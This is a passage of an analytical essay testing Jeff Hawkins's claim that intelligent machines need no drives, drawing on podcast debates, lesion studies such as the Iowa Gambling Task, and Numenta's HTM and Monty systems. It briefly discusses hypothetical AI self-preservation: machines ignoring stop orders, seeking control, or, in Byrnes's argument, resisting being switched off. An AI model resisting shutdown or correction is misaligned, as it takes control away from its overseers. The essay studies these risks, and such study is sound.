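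Hawkins does not estimate how likely either of his two conditions is to be met. If each had a one in a hundred chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in ten thousand. But if a machine that ignores orders to stop also tries to gain the means to protect itself, and succeeds half the time, the chance of both would be one in two hundred, or fifty times higher. Hawkins's reply is much stronger if a machine's refusal to stop gives it no reason to seek control.

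### Conquerors and germs

Hawkins answers his opponents' objection that indigenous peoples also felt secure until foreigners arrived with better weapons and destroyed them, and that people today may be just as wrong to feel secure about machines. He finds some truth in this. But he says that the invaders acted out of greed and a desire for fame and dominance, all of which come from the old brain, and that their technology only helped them. He adds that more indigenous people died from diseases the invaders brought than from direct attack, and that intelligence did not cause those deaths, since germs have none.

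The germs killed on a huge scale without being intelligent, which supports his view of self-replication. But this example does not show that intelligence is harmless, and the germs arrived on ships that took considerable intelligence to build and sail.

He also describes the germs as having a drive to multiply, although bacteria have no brains. He seems to mean that natural selection made them multiply. This fits his argument at the end of the chapter that drives come from evolution, and that a machine that does not replicate or evolve will therefore not suddenly want to dominate anyone.

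This is a better argument than the one from anatomy, because a finding that the neocortex helps produce drives would not refute it. But it does not rule out drives that come from training by reward, which requires no replication.

### The conversations with Fridman and Harris

Hawkins has twice been a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show hosted by an AI researcher. In the first interview, *Jeff Hawkins* (2019), he divided the brain into the neocortex and older parts, as he does in his books. He granted that nobody can completely understand the neocortex in isolation, but thought that people could understand a lot of it by considering just a few of its connections to the older parts. Fridman said in his introduction that critics complained of a lack of empirical evidence for Hawkins's models.

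Before the second conversation, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*, 2021), Hawkins had debated the dangers of AI with Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host with a doctorate in neuroscience. By Hawkins's account, when Harris referred to his intuition, Hawkins stopped him and said this was the crux of the problem. Hawkins said that Harris was using intuition, while he himself was describing something he understood and was already building. He told Fridman that people who fear intelligent machines do not know how intelligence works in the brain, so they imagine something like a human or an animal. Fridman said he disagreed with both Harris's intuitions and Hawkins's reply.

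Fridman first pressed Hawkins on the will to live. Hawkins was certain that a machine could model the world deeply and not care whether anyone switched it off or destroyed it. Fridman did not find this obvious. He suggested that knowing it will end gives an agent urgency that helps it reach its goals, and that an agent without that urgency might be lazy. Hawkins conceded that an artificial neocortex might be useless without some motivation, but he insisted that the motivation would not come from the neocortex. He said that what goals to give the machine was a legitimate question and that the answer depends on the application.

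Fridman then brought up driving in Manhattan, where a pedestrian may step into the road and look away, trusting the driver not to hit them. He thought a car would need a deep understanding of human nature to handle this. Hawkins said a car could learn that, just as a person can learn about the culture of apes without being an ape, and could know a great deal about people without ever deciding that it was tired of driving them around.

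Hawkins explained his confidence by comparing his machine to a computer, which he said will never add another register (a small storage slot in the processor) to itself, whatever software it runs. Fridman replied that Twitter's engineers understood how its early recommendation system worked, but not how it would change society once millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that builders cannot predict every use of a machine and pointed out that people use computers to make viruses. But he considered machines with their own purposes a different case, because they cannot arise unless somebody deliberately makes them.

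The register is a weak comparison. A processor has a fixed number of registers, but it can run a harmful program as easily as a useful one. If a machine's goals are part of what it learns, they are more like the program, and no one can tell what they are from the design of the processor.

Hawkins also said he worried that he was wrong about parts of the theory, including how columns vote and whether each column is an independent modelling system. Neither doubt is directly about drives, but he was claiming to know how a machine would behave before anyone had finished building it. He thought finishing it would take a few years if all went well.

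Hawkins called AI a dangerous technology, perhaps a particularly dangerous one, and said he was "totally worried about it". He thought that people would apply it badly and that the results could be very bad. But he denied that an AI system would, on its own, put humanity's survival at risk. He accepted that intelligent machines would sometimes ignore people's commands, as his car does when it brakes, but he did not think they would do so because they had developed purposes of their own.

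When Fridman described automated factories that make robots, Hawkins said this was the right thing to worry about, because self-replication is dangerous in both the physical and the virtual world. Fridman replied that companies might make a lot of money from systems that reproduce. Hawkins said society would have to regulate such systems, as it regulates other profitable things that do harm, and added, "don't ever, ever create a self replicating system". He doubted that anybody would, within the next hundred years, build a factory that could make other factories and find its own materials and energy. That estimate does not cover software, which can copy itself without a factory.

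### Language models and misuse

Hawkins called a chapter of the book "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". The book came out more than a year before ChatGPT made large language models famous, but his criteria for intelligence apply to them. Hawkins holds that an intelligent system learns a model of the world by moving through it and keeps learning as the world changes. He observed that most of AI's successes had come on static problems, such as Go, whose rules are fixed. A language model learns mainly from text that people have written, and its developers usually stop training it before they release it, so it is not intelligent by his criteria.

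The first of these shortcomings is debatable. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can learn from books. He also accepts virtual movement, and an agent that uses a language model to browse the web moves in that sense. The second shortcoming remains if the agent retains nothing between tasks.

But if language models are not intelligent in Hawkins's sense, his main reason for calling intelligence benign does not apply to them. He based it on how an artificial neocortex would work, and he regards language models as a different kind of machine. They might lack drives too, but someone would have to establish that by studying how developers train them and how they behave, rather than from the anatomy of the brain.

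Hawkins is more worried about what people will do with AI. He wrote in 2021 that people were already using it to track others, influence elections and spread propaganda, and that truly intelligent machines would make these abuses worse. Intelligent weapons can act without human supervision, so somebody could deploy tens of thousands of them. He did not consider this an existential risk, because he thought a person using such machines would be unlikely to kill everyone. He thought a ban on AI research would be difficult and might be against humanity's interests, and he preferred enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons.

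This differs greatly from his position in 2004, when he ranked intelligent machines among the least dangerous technologies and saw no early need for restrictions. In 2021 he still believed that intelligence does not produce motives and that self-replication is the greater threat.

Hawkins's more recent concern about misuse weakens his earlier assurance about how intelligent machines would be designed. He concedes that a rogue team could, in theory, build intelligent machines that wanted to replicate, though he thinks this is highly unlikely and says it would not happen quickly. Most designers may have no reason to build such a machine, but the assurance holds only if everyone who could build one chooses not to.

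## Evidence from neuroscience on whether thinking can be separated from wanting

Hawkins bases his claim that a system can be intelligent without drives of its own on the division of labour he sees between the neocortex and the old brain. Biologists who compare species have evidence on whether the brain has an old part and a new part as he describes. Neurologists have evidence on the harder question of whether people still think well after damage to the areas that make one option seem better than another.

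### One learning method across the neocortex

Hawkins gives several reasons in *A Thousand Brains* to think that the neocortex uses one method everywhere. One is that its circuits are similar throughout, although he grants that some regions have more of certain cells and a few have a cell type that the others lack. The human neocortex also expanded within a few million years, which Hawkins thinks was too little time for several complicated new abilities to evolve, but enough for more copies of one thing. He also notes that the visual regions take on other work in blind people, and that people can do things their brains did not evolve to do, such as program computers and make ice cream.

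The evidence from blind people is the most direct, because it suggests that a region's job depends on the signals that reach it. The neocortex's fast expansion is weaker evidence, since the human cerebellum and thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old brain, also grew a great deal. People's ability to program computers and make ice cream shows that human learning is very general, but not that the neocortex learns by itself.

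The uniformity of the neocortex also supports Hawkins's argument less than it seems to. The neocortex includes areas behind the forehead that help people weigh one option against another. If the circuits in these areas are like the circuits for vision, they must differ mainly in what they connect to. An engineer who copied the general circuit and connected it to a source of reward might therefore build a machine that also weighs options. Hawkins can reply that the machine would not do so if the engineer left out that connection.

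### The trouble with an "old" brain

Many people outside neuroscience picture the human brain as a reptile's brain with newer layers on top. *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, partly blames the astronomer Carl Sagan. Psychologists have believed it too, and Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, urge them to stop. The three reject the ideas that evolution added new structures over old ones and that these additions gave animals more complex abilities, such as language. They write that both ideas are still common in introductory psychology textbooks, although neurobiologists discredited them long ago.

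Hawkins says that a crocodile's brain is roughly equivalent to a human brain without a proper neocortex. But crocodiles and birds both have a pallium, the part of the vertebrate brain that includes the neocortex in mammals. The cells in a bird's pallium are arranged differently from those in a mammal's, though some evidence suggests that they connect in similar ways. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared birds with primates and found no obvious difference in intelligence between animals with the same number of nerve cells in these areas. So the neocortex is probably one version of a very old structure.

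This weakens Hawkins's account of how the brain evolved more than his case for building machines without drives. An engineer who wants to leave a function out of a machine needs to know only whether the rest will work without it, not when the function evolved.

The structures Hawkins would leave out seem to take part in thinking, which is more awkward for his argument. Janacsek, in *Subcortical cognition*, argues that networks, rather than isolated structures, carry out cognitive functions, and that anatomy and evolution give reasons to expect a wide range of structures below the cortex to play prominent roles. Phillips (2025), in *The Integrative Brain*, similarly treats prediction as a principle of the whole brain, including its older structures. Hawkins takes prediction as the mark of intelligence, so his argument depends on prediction being mainly a function of the neocortex.

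The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further, saying in Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn't Think the Way You Think It Does* (2021) that the usual mental categories, including perception and memory, are "poor guides" to how the brain is built and works. "Thinking" and "wanting" may be no better. If so, it is risky to assume that each has its own piece of tissue, which an engineer can copy or omit. An engineer might still be able to separate them in a machine, since a machine doesn't have to be built like a brain.

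### Patients who know better and choose badly

In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead and near the midline. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes people who had been intelligent and successful before the damage. Afterwards they had trouble planning a day's work and choosing friends, and they made decisions that lost them money and social standing. Yet their IQ, language, logic and basic working memory were normal. They also expressed and felt less emotion than the situation called for.

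One patient, known as E.V.R., solved social problems and ethical dilemmas as well as healthy people did when researchers posed them verbally. But in his own life he kept deciding against his interests and did not learn from his mistakes. No laboratory test could detect this impairment until Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed what is now called the Iowa Gambling Task, which they reported in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994).

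A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this. The first ten cards of each deck give the following results.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, $1,250 in total | −$250 |
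| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

The researchers compared 44 healthy people with E.V.R. and six patients who had similar damage. Healthy players tried all the decks, favoured the two that paid $100 for a while, and then moved to the two that paid $50. The patients began the same way but kept going back to the $100 decks. After a large loss they avoided the deck, which was normal, but they returned to it a few cards later. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general was not the cause. E.V.R. took the test three more times, a month later, the day after that, and after six months, and did not improve.

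Bechara and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to show this rise before taking a card from a risky deck, apparently before they could say the deck was risky. The patients never showed it, and some of them kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

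Damasio explains these results with his somatic marker hypothesis. The ventromedial cortex learns which feelings have accompanied which kinds of situation. When a similar situation comes up, the cortex sets off the old feeling, either in the body or only in the brain's picture of the body, and this marks an option as good or bad before the person has reasoned about it. The person can then drop most options and reason about the rest. Without the markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and often goes wrong.

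Patients with ventromedial damage offer some support for Hawkins's argument. They could describe the world accurately, reason about it and pass intelligence tests, yet they made very bad choices, so knowing and choosing depend on partly different brain systems. But the damage was in the neocortex, and it harmed their ability to act on what things were worth. In Damasio's account, valuation depends on a circuit that runs through the cortex and deeper structures such as the amygdala and the brainstem. This doesn't show that wanting starts in the neocortex. The ventromedial cortex may store learned links to feelings that arise elsewhere, which would be consistent with Hawkins's theory.

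Whether the patients were less intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. They had lost little if intelligence means having a good model of the world, as Hawkins holds, but a great deal if it means reaching goals in many settings.

### The dispute over the card game

Some of the Iowa results are weaker than others. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that healthy players knew more than had been noticed by the Iowa researchers, who had asked only what players knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students much more detailed questions after the first 20 cards and after every ten from then on, and asked another 20 the original questions. At every stage, most of the students given the detailed questions could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results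 so far. Nearly all those who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choice. These results suggest that players' success can be explained without an unconscious hunch.

They also explained the patients' choices differently, as trouble reversing a preference. Decks A and B look good at first, especially B, which pays out repeatedly before its one large penalty, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in this part of the brain learned to touch one pattern on a screen and avoid another. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the wrong pattern. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later reordered the Iowa cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage did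 about as well as healthy people.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patients could not value future outcomes at all. The Iowa group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005). They wrote that their theory was about whether an emotional signal helps a person choose, whether or not the person is conscious of the facts. A person needs a signal to stop in order to drop an old habit, and they thought that signal was itself emotional. They also pointed out that Maia and McClelland's students often knew the better strategy but did not follow it.

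Later work has not settled the matter. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin responses and knowledge in the same players and found that learning followed knowledge, not differences in bodily response. *The Psychologist* describes three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which people decided how far to pump up a balloon. The studies found little sign that bodily reactions shaped the decisions. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, reanalyzed the students' choices and found that even healthy people liked deck B. Those who answered the original questions took an average of 27 cards from it and only about 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount. Chiu and colleagues concluded that players go by how often they win and that the data support neither side.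 A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still presents both an emotional and a cognitive account of how people learn the game.

Damasio argues that knowledge leads to good choices only when combined with emotion, while Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients have trouble changing a habit after its rewards change. This dispute has limited bearing on Hawkins's argument, because on both accounts some people know what they should do and don't do it. An accurate model of the world is therefore not enough to produce sensible action.

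The same kind of damage can also be an advantage. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. Players got $2.50 if they won and lost the dollar if they didn't. Each dollar bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time. Fifteen patients with damage to areas involved in emotion bet in 84 percent of rounds, and 19 healthy people in 58 percent. The patients finished with $25.70 on average, and the healthy players with $22.80. Most of the difference in betting appeared after losses, when healthy people became cautious and the patients kept betting as before.

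This result supports Hawkins's view that a mind can do without some of its emotions, and sometimes does better without them. It does not show that a mind can do without valuation, since the patients kept their winnings as a gift certificate and presumably preferred a larger one. Steady betting made money because the odds were favorable. The same patients had all done badly in the Iowa game, where bold choices lose money.

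None of these people lacked wants altogether, and the Iowa patients were if anything too keen on the decks that paid $100. Most of the people studied had also grown up with undamaged brains. Someone who learned to reason over decades of caring about the results may keep the skill after losing some of the caring, and this would be little evidence about a machine that never cared about anything. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, by Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, is more relevant because it describes two adults with prefrontal damage from before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour, so a child can apparently acquire ordinary mental abilities without this area. However, there were only two of them, and their other reward circuits were presumably working.

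### How the brain selects actions, and perhaps thoughts

Those other circuits include the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that Hawkins counts as old. They form loops with the cortex. Signals from a patch of cortex go to the striatum, where the basal ganglia receive most of their input. The signals then pass to output cells, to the thalamus, and back to the cortex.

The output cells of the basal ganglia normally inhibit the thalamus. When striatal cells for a particular action fire strongly enough, they inhibit the matching output cells, the thalamus excites the cortex, and the action goes ahead. Another route through the basal ganglia has the opposite effect and helps to suppress competing actions. The cortex can therefore half-prepare several movements while the loops allow one to go ahead.

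Dopamine affects which one gets through. Cells in the midbrain release more of it when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. In the standard mathematical account, the signal is

*δ* = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward a person has just received and *V* is the reward the person still expects. (Most versions also discount later rewards.) Suppose someone in a strange town has no particular hope of a meal, so that *V*(now) is 2, and then smells a bakery, which raises *V*(next) to 5. The person has eaten nothing, so *r* is 0, but the signal is +3. Dopamine strengthens the connections that were active just before, and the person becomes more likely to take that street again. With repetition, value spreads backwards from the bread to the smell, the street and the decision to turn left.

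Dopamine also affects action from moment to moment. People with Parkinson's disease lose many of the cells that make it, and they find it hard to start a movement even when they know what they want to do.

Similar loops run through the prefrontal cortex, which plays a large part in planning and holding things in mind. These loops may select thoughts as other loops select movements, though the evidence is stronger for movements. Damasio similarly proposed that an emotional response could bias reasoning unconsciously, through dopamine among other routes.

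Hawkins accepts that something outside the neocortex must choose between finished plans. The loops raise the possibility that valuation begins much earlier. Someone who plans a journey has to decide which route to consider first, when to give up on it and whether to look at a map. If dopamine influences each of these choices, a person is valuing things throughout the planning, and an engineer who copied only the neocortex might build a machine that plans poorly.

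### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts most of Hawkins's framework but thinks such AI could cause a catastrophe. To repair the theory, he has proposed dividing the brain by whether each part learns from scratch rather than by how long ago it evolved.

In Byrnes's model, the learning subsystem includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia, and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. It is useless to an animal at birth and becomes useful with experience. Simple versions of it go back to the earliest vertebrates. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has largely innate responses. It supplies the signals that make food good and falling off a cliff bad. A learner that starts from nothing cannot tell that making friends is better than meeting a lion, so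 Byrnes thinks some part of the brain has to contain that information from the start.

Byrnes's revision avoids most of the objections from comparative anatomy, because it does not depend on whether a crocodile has something like a neocortex. He also keeps Hawkins's distinction between intelligence and the source of motivation, but he places much of wanting inside the learning subsystem. Wanting to pay off a loan, for example, has to be learned. When somebody thinks "I really want to get out of debt", Byrnes says, connections in the neocortex store what debt means, and connections in the striatum store the fact that the person wants to be rid of it.

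He uses the example of a robot building a settlement on Mars to show why a machine would need the same thing. The settlement needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which has run out. The robot has to recognise that an idea for finding lubricant is good. A simple steering program contains no information about lubricants, so the robot must learn that the oxygen machine is valuable because it helps the settlement, that the gear is valuable because it helps the oxygen machine, and so on down to the lubricant. This is the backward spread of value in the equation for dopamine.

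These learned values can diverge from the signals that produced them. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, who describes in *A Thousand Brains* how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and favours its doing so. People often overrule urges that evolution gave them. Hawkins finds this hopeful in humans, but a machine that did the same would have learned to disregard the motives its designer gave it.

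Byrnes also acknowledges that the theory does not fully explain why people want others to like them. On this view the desire comes from the steering subsystem, which is too simple to detect whether a person is popular. The neocortex can work that out but does not produce the desire. He suspects that the steering subsystem responds to crude signs and that the brain learns to connect these with more complicated situations, but he regards the details as unsolved. Engineers who wanted a machine to care about the welfare of the people around it would have a similar problem, because they would have to write a simple program that could detect something complicated.

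### Whether hard thinking needs reward

Byrnes was once enthusiastic about building a learner with no reward. It would only predict, rather like the neocortex by itself in Hawkins's account, and people could consult it like a reference book. He came to doubt that such a machine could be very capable.

A system that learns by prediction keeps the ideas that turn out to be true and drops those that don't. This works for the weather but not for self-fulfilling ideas. "I will raise my arm" is correct whenever the brain acts on it, and so is "I will keep my arm still", so the system can't use accuracy to choose between them. Byrnes argues that strategies for thinking have the same problem. "When I meet a problem like this, I will break it into parts" comes true for anyone who follows it, but so does "I will stare out of the window". The first strategy is better because it tends to lead to a solution,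 and a learner needs something like reward to register that.

Answering an easy question may not require wanting, because the answer comes to mind on its own. Solving a hard problem takes many decisions about what to try next and when to abandon an approach. Byrnes therefore expects a system that only predicts to do well on easy questions and struggle with hard problems, though he allows that people may find a way to make it work without reward.

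A machine that only predicts might solve hard problems in at least two ways. It could learn from the recorded work of people who were good at solving problems, and continue a new problem the way they would have. Those people needed rewards to learn their methods, but the machine would only need to copy them. It could also predict the result of each strategy and leave a person, or a simple fixed rule, to pick the one most likely to succeed. That still involves valuation, but outside the learner. Developers of current language models first train them to predict text and then commonly reward them for correct solutions to hard problems. Byrnes argues that hard thinking requires reward, but this practice suggests only that reward is useful for it.

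### Valuation without a wish to survive

Even if Byrnes is right, Hawkins could answer with good reason that a machine that needs to value something need not value its own survival, and certainly need not want children. A program rewarded for finding valid proofs would learn to prefer promising lines of attack to hopeless ones, without feeling hunger or fear of death. The brain's dopamine signal can serve this purpose as well as it serves hunger, since the equation that describes the signal contains a reward but does not specify what the reward is for.

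Hawkins had already conceded to Fridman that an artificial neocortex may need some motivation, so this answer requires him to concede little more. But it changes his claim from "a system can be intelligent and have no drives of its own" to "a system can be intelligent and have none of the drives that evolution gave animals". The evidence about the brain makes the first claim doubtful for any machine that has to plan for itself, but gives little reason to doubt the second.

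The weaker version leaves open what a machine would do to pursue whatever it does value. Byrnes argues elsewhere that even a robot that only had to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and no study of patients can confirm or refute that. Lesions show which parts of the brain a person needs for a particular ability, and anatomy shows where animals get their motives, but engineers can't use either to predict what a different kind of learner will come to value after training on a reward someone chose for it.

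## What the systems built on Hawkins's theory contain

Hawkins's colleagues have written software that follows his theory, so anyone can check it for something like a drive. Numenta developed the older of the two main systems, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), from the ideas in *On Intelligence*. HTM predicts the next item in a stream of data. The newer system, Monty, recognises objects by moving a sensor over them.

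### How hierarchical temporal memory works

HTM takes one reading at a time, such as the load on a web server, and turns it into a long string of ones and zeros, nearly all zeros. A typical network has 2,048 small groups of cells, of which about 40 are active at once. Similar readings activate many of the same groups, so the network treats a load of 41 percent much like one of 40 percent.

Which cells become active within each group depends on what came before. A server may reach 40 percent while rising in the morning and again while falling in the evening. Both readings activate the same groups but different cells within them, and those cells prime different cells to become active next. The network can then predict a rise in the morning and a fall in the evening from the same number. It learns these patterns continuously from the data stream, without labels or rewards.

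People mostly use HTM to detect when something unusual happens. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, explain how a failed prediction becomes an alarm. At each step the network makes several predictions. When the next reading arrives, the program gives it a score *s*, which is 0 if one of the predictions was exactly right and 1 if the reading was far from what the network expected. Some streams are always hard to predict, so the program compares the score with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of recent scores, in effect calculating

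*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

The program raises an alarm when a score is unlikely enough given recent scores. If recent scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.4 is six standard deviations above the mean, and something has almost certainly changed. In a noisier stream, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same score is ordinary.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

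Lavin and Ahmad, who both worked at Numenta, wrote the paper to introduce a test for such programs. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark had 58 files of readings, including server loads, temperatures inside industrial machines and activity on social media. People marked the anomalies by hand. A detector earned more points for an early alarm than for a late one, and lost points for false alarms and missed anomalies. On the final scale, a detector that never raised an alarm scored 0 and a perfect one scored 100.

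HTM scored 64.7, a detector from Twitter 47.1, one from the online shop Etsy 35.7, and random guessing 16.8. Only HTM detected a subtle change in one industrial machine's readings that preceded a catastrophic failure. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, Ahmad and Purdy (2016) again reported leading results on the benchmark and demonstrated HTM on financial data.

But Numenta had written both the test and the winning program. The benchmark also set each detector's alarm threshold on the same files it used to score the detector, which probably made all the scores too high. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that most examples in popular test sets, including those from Numenta, Yahoo and NASA, had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion. Researchers still complain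 about such tests, and *PaAno* (2026) describes common benchmarks in which some marked anomalies look just like normal data.

HTM did less well in a comparison from outside Numenta, *Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. One measure in the comparison was the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous point as more suspicious than a random normal one. On one series, HTM scored 0.88, while the best three methods scored about 0.99. HTM is a respectable detector, and engineers still use it. *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025), for example, combines it with statistical tests. But these results give little reason to think Numenta had found the brain's general method of learning.

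### A predictor that wants nothing

HTM is the clearest example of Hawkins's claim that a system can be intelligent and have no drives of its own. If a machine it monitors breaks down, HTM raises an alarm. If the unusual readings continue, HTM learns to predict them and the alarms stop. It has no preference for a working machine over a broken one, and nothing in it resists being switched off.

Somebody still has to decide which errors matter more. In a factory, a missed fault can stop production, so the owner will accept some false alarms. The manager of a large data centre may prefer missing the occasional failed server to sending technicians out for nothing. The benchmark represents these preferences with different sets of penalties, which affect where the alarm threshold is set. The network can make the same predictions for both customers because their preferences are applied outside it.

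This arrangement works because HTM does so little. In the benchmark, it reads a single timestamped number, cannot choose what to look at next, and outputs only a score. A tide table also makes predictions without having wants, and nobody takes that as evidence about intelligent machines. Hawkins himself later came to think that an intelligent system must learn by moving, which HTM does not do. HTM shows that prediction does not require wants, which few of his critics would deny, but it is too simple to show whether intelligence requires them.

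### How Monty learns and recognises objects

Monty is closer to what Hawkins has in mind. It is the first system built by the Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, and is named after Vernon Mountcastle. It has three kinds of part. Sensor modules turn raw input into a standard message that gives a feature, its location and its orientation. Learning modules, which the designers based on cortical columns, store objects and recognise them. A motor system moves the sensor.

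In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) published the first measurements of what Monty can do. They used 77 household objects, such as mugs, forks and boxes, in a simulated world. Monty sees only a small patch of an object at a time, through a simulated camera that also measures depth. During training, the researchers tell Monty which object it is looking at and how the object is turned. Monty stores each feature with its location, so its model of a mug is a set of points in space.

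To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of possibilities, each consisting of an object, an orientation and a place on the object where the sensor might be. After each movement, it works out where the sensor would now be under each possibility and compares what it senses with what it has stored for that place. A match raises the possibility's score, and a mismatch in shape lowers it. Colour can raise a score but never directly lower one, so Monty can still recognise a blue mug when it has seen only red ones.

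The researchers then made the task harder in several ways.

| Test | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| With noise added | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also learns quickly. After one view of each object, it identified about half of them correctly, compared with 1.3 percent by guessing. A standard image-recognition network matched Monty at naming objects only if it had first trained on 14 million other images. When the researchers taught the objects one after another, the network forgot the earlier ones, while Monty mostly retained them.

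These are good results on a narrow task, in which the objects sit still, one at a time, in empty space. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with objects that move, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. Monty is also meant to learn without being told what it is looking at, but they did not test that.

Monty's speed counts against Hawkins's argument that learning must wait for the physical world. Monty learns by moving, as Hawkins recommends, but in a simulation, which can run as fast as the computer allows. It is one case in which his own kind of machine does not need years of experience. This does not refute his argument, because learning the shape of a fork is very different from learning chemistry, and many subjects have no good simulation.

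### Where Monty's goals come from

Monty's designers wrote the rules for where its sensor moves next, and these rules do not depend on what Monty has learned. During training, a sensor that works like an eye follows a fixed spiral, while one that works like a finger follows the object's surface, keeping to prominent curves such as the rim of a cup. When Monty has to recognise an object, the finger-like sensor uses the same routine, and the eye-like sensor can move at random, stepping back if it moves off the object.

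Monty can also choose a movement by using its models, and this is where goals come in. The designers call the result a goal state: a location and orientation that the sensor should occupy. Each learning module has a part that produces them. If the module's best guess is a mug and its second-best is a soup can, it lays one stored model over the other and looks for the place where they differ most. In symbols, it picks the point *i* on the first object for which

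min*ⱼ* ‖*xᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖

is largest, where *x* and *y* are the points of the two models. This is the distance from a point on the mug to the nearest point on the can. The largest distance is at the handle, so the module asks the motor system to look there. If it finds a handle, the can drops out.

This policy made only a small difference in the tests. The finger-like sensor identified 96.4 percent of objects with it and 95.6 percent without it, and the policy reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Monty learned with preset movements and used goal states only to recognise what it had already learned, so a machine that learns by moving does not need goals in order to learn. Leadholm and colleagues compare its exploration to that of rats that learned the layout of a maze without a reward. The comparison is limited, because a rat has its own reasons to explore, while Monty's designers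 had to supply a routine.

Even so, the results only partly fit Hawkins's comparison of the neocortex to a map. The points stored in the learning module are like a map, but the module also proposes where to go. The designers modeled the module on a cortical column, so they have put a source of goals inside the part that copies the neocortex. These goals are instrumental, since Monty looks at the handle to identify the mug, and it identifies the mug because its designers set it that task.

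*The Thousand Brains Project* describes how longer chains of goals should work in future versions. A chain might start with an "innate requirement", such as a person's wish for more energy. A module that models alertness turns this into the goal of making coffee and passes that goal to a module that models the kitchen, which calls on another that models the coffee machine. Eventually one of the goals is simple enough for the motor system to carry out. This agrees with Hawkins's 2021 account, in which the old brain supplies the hunger. The example takes the first requirement as given, but whether the system is safe or dangerous could depend entirely on that requirement and the goals the modules derive from it.

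The current Monty also does not have to choose between different purposes. When several modules propose goal states, the motor system takes the one with the highest confidence, which depends on how much evidence the module has for its best guess. This is reasonable while all the modules are being used to identify the same object. It would not work for Hawkins's hungry animal, which may be quite certain that there is food across the field but should still avoid the tigers. A machine with more than one purpose needs a way to compare how good the outcomes are, which Monty does not yet have.

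None of Monty's goals resembles a drive. A goal state ends when the sensor arrives, and nothing keeps pushing Monty to look at handles. This supports the weaker claim that a machine can learn and plan a little without the drives evolution gave animals. It also fits Hawkins's claim that a machine will have dangerous drives only if designers put them in, since Monty's designers wrote its rules of movement by hand. But Monty could hardly have provided evidence against these claims, because it can't change anything in its simulated world. It also has no model of the computer it runs on, so it can't discover that being switched off would interrupt its work.

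Later versions of Monty may be a better test of Hawkins's argument. *The Thousand Brains Project* says they will certainly use reinforcement learning, among other techniques, so the designers will not have written all of their behaviour by hand. Hawkins co-wrote both papers on Monty, and in the more recent one he and his colleagues suggest using such systems to control farm pests, maintain renewable-energy equipment and provide medical ultrasound where resources are limited. The main text does not discuss whether the systems could be dangerous.

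### "Less than five years"

According to the EE Times summary quoted on steve.blog, Hawkins told the iHuman conference in December 2014 that progress was "incremental but also exponential". He then said of the effort to reverse-engineer the neocortex, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe."

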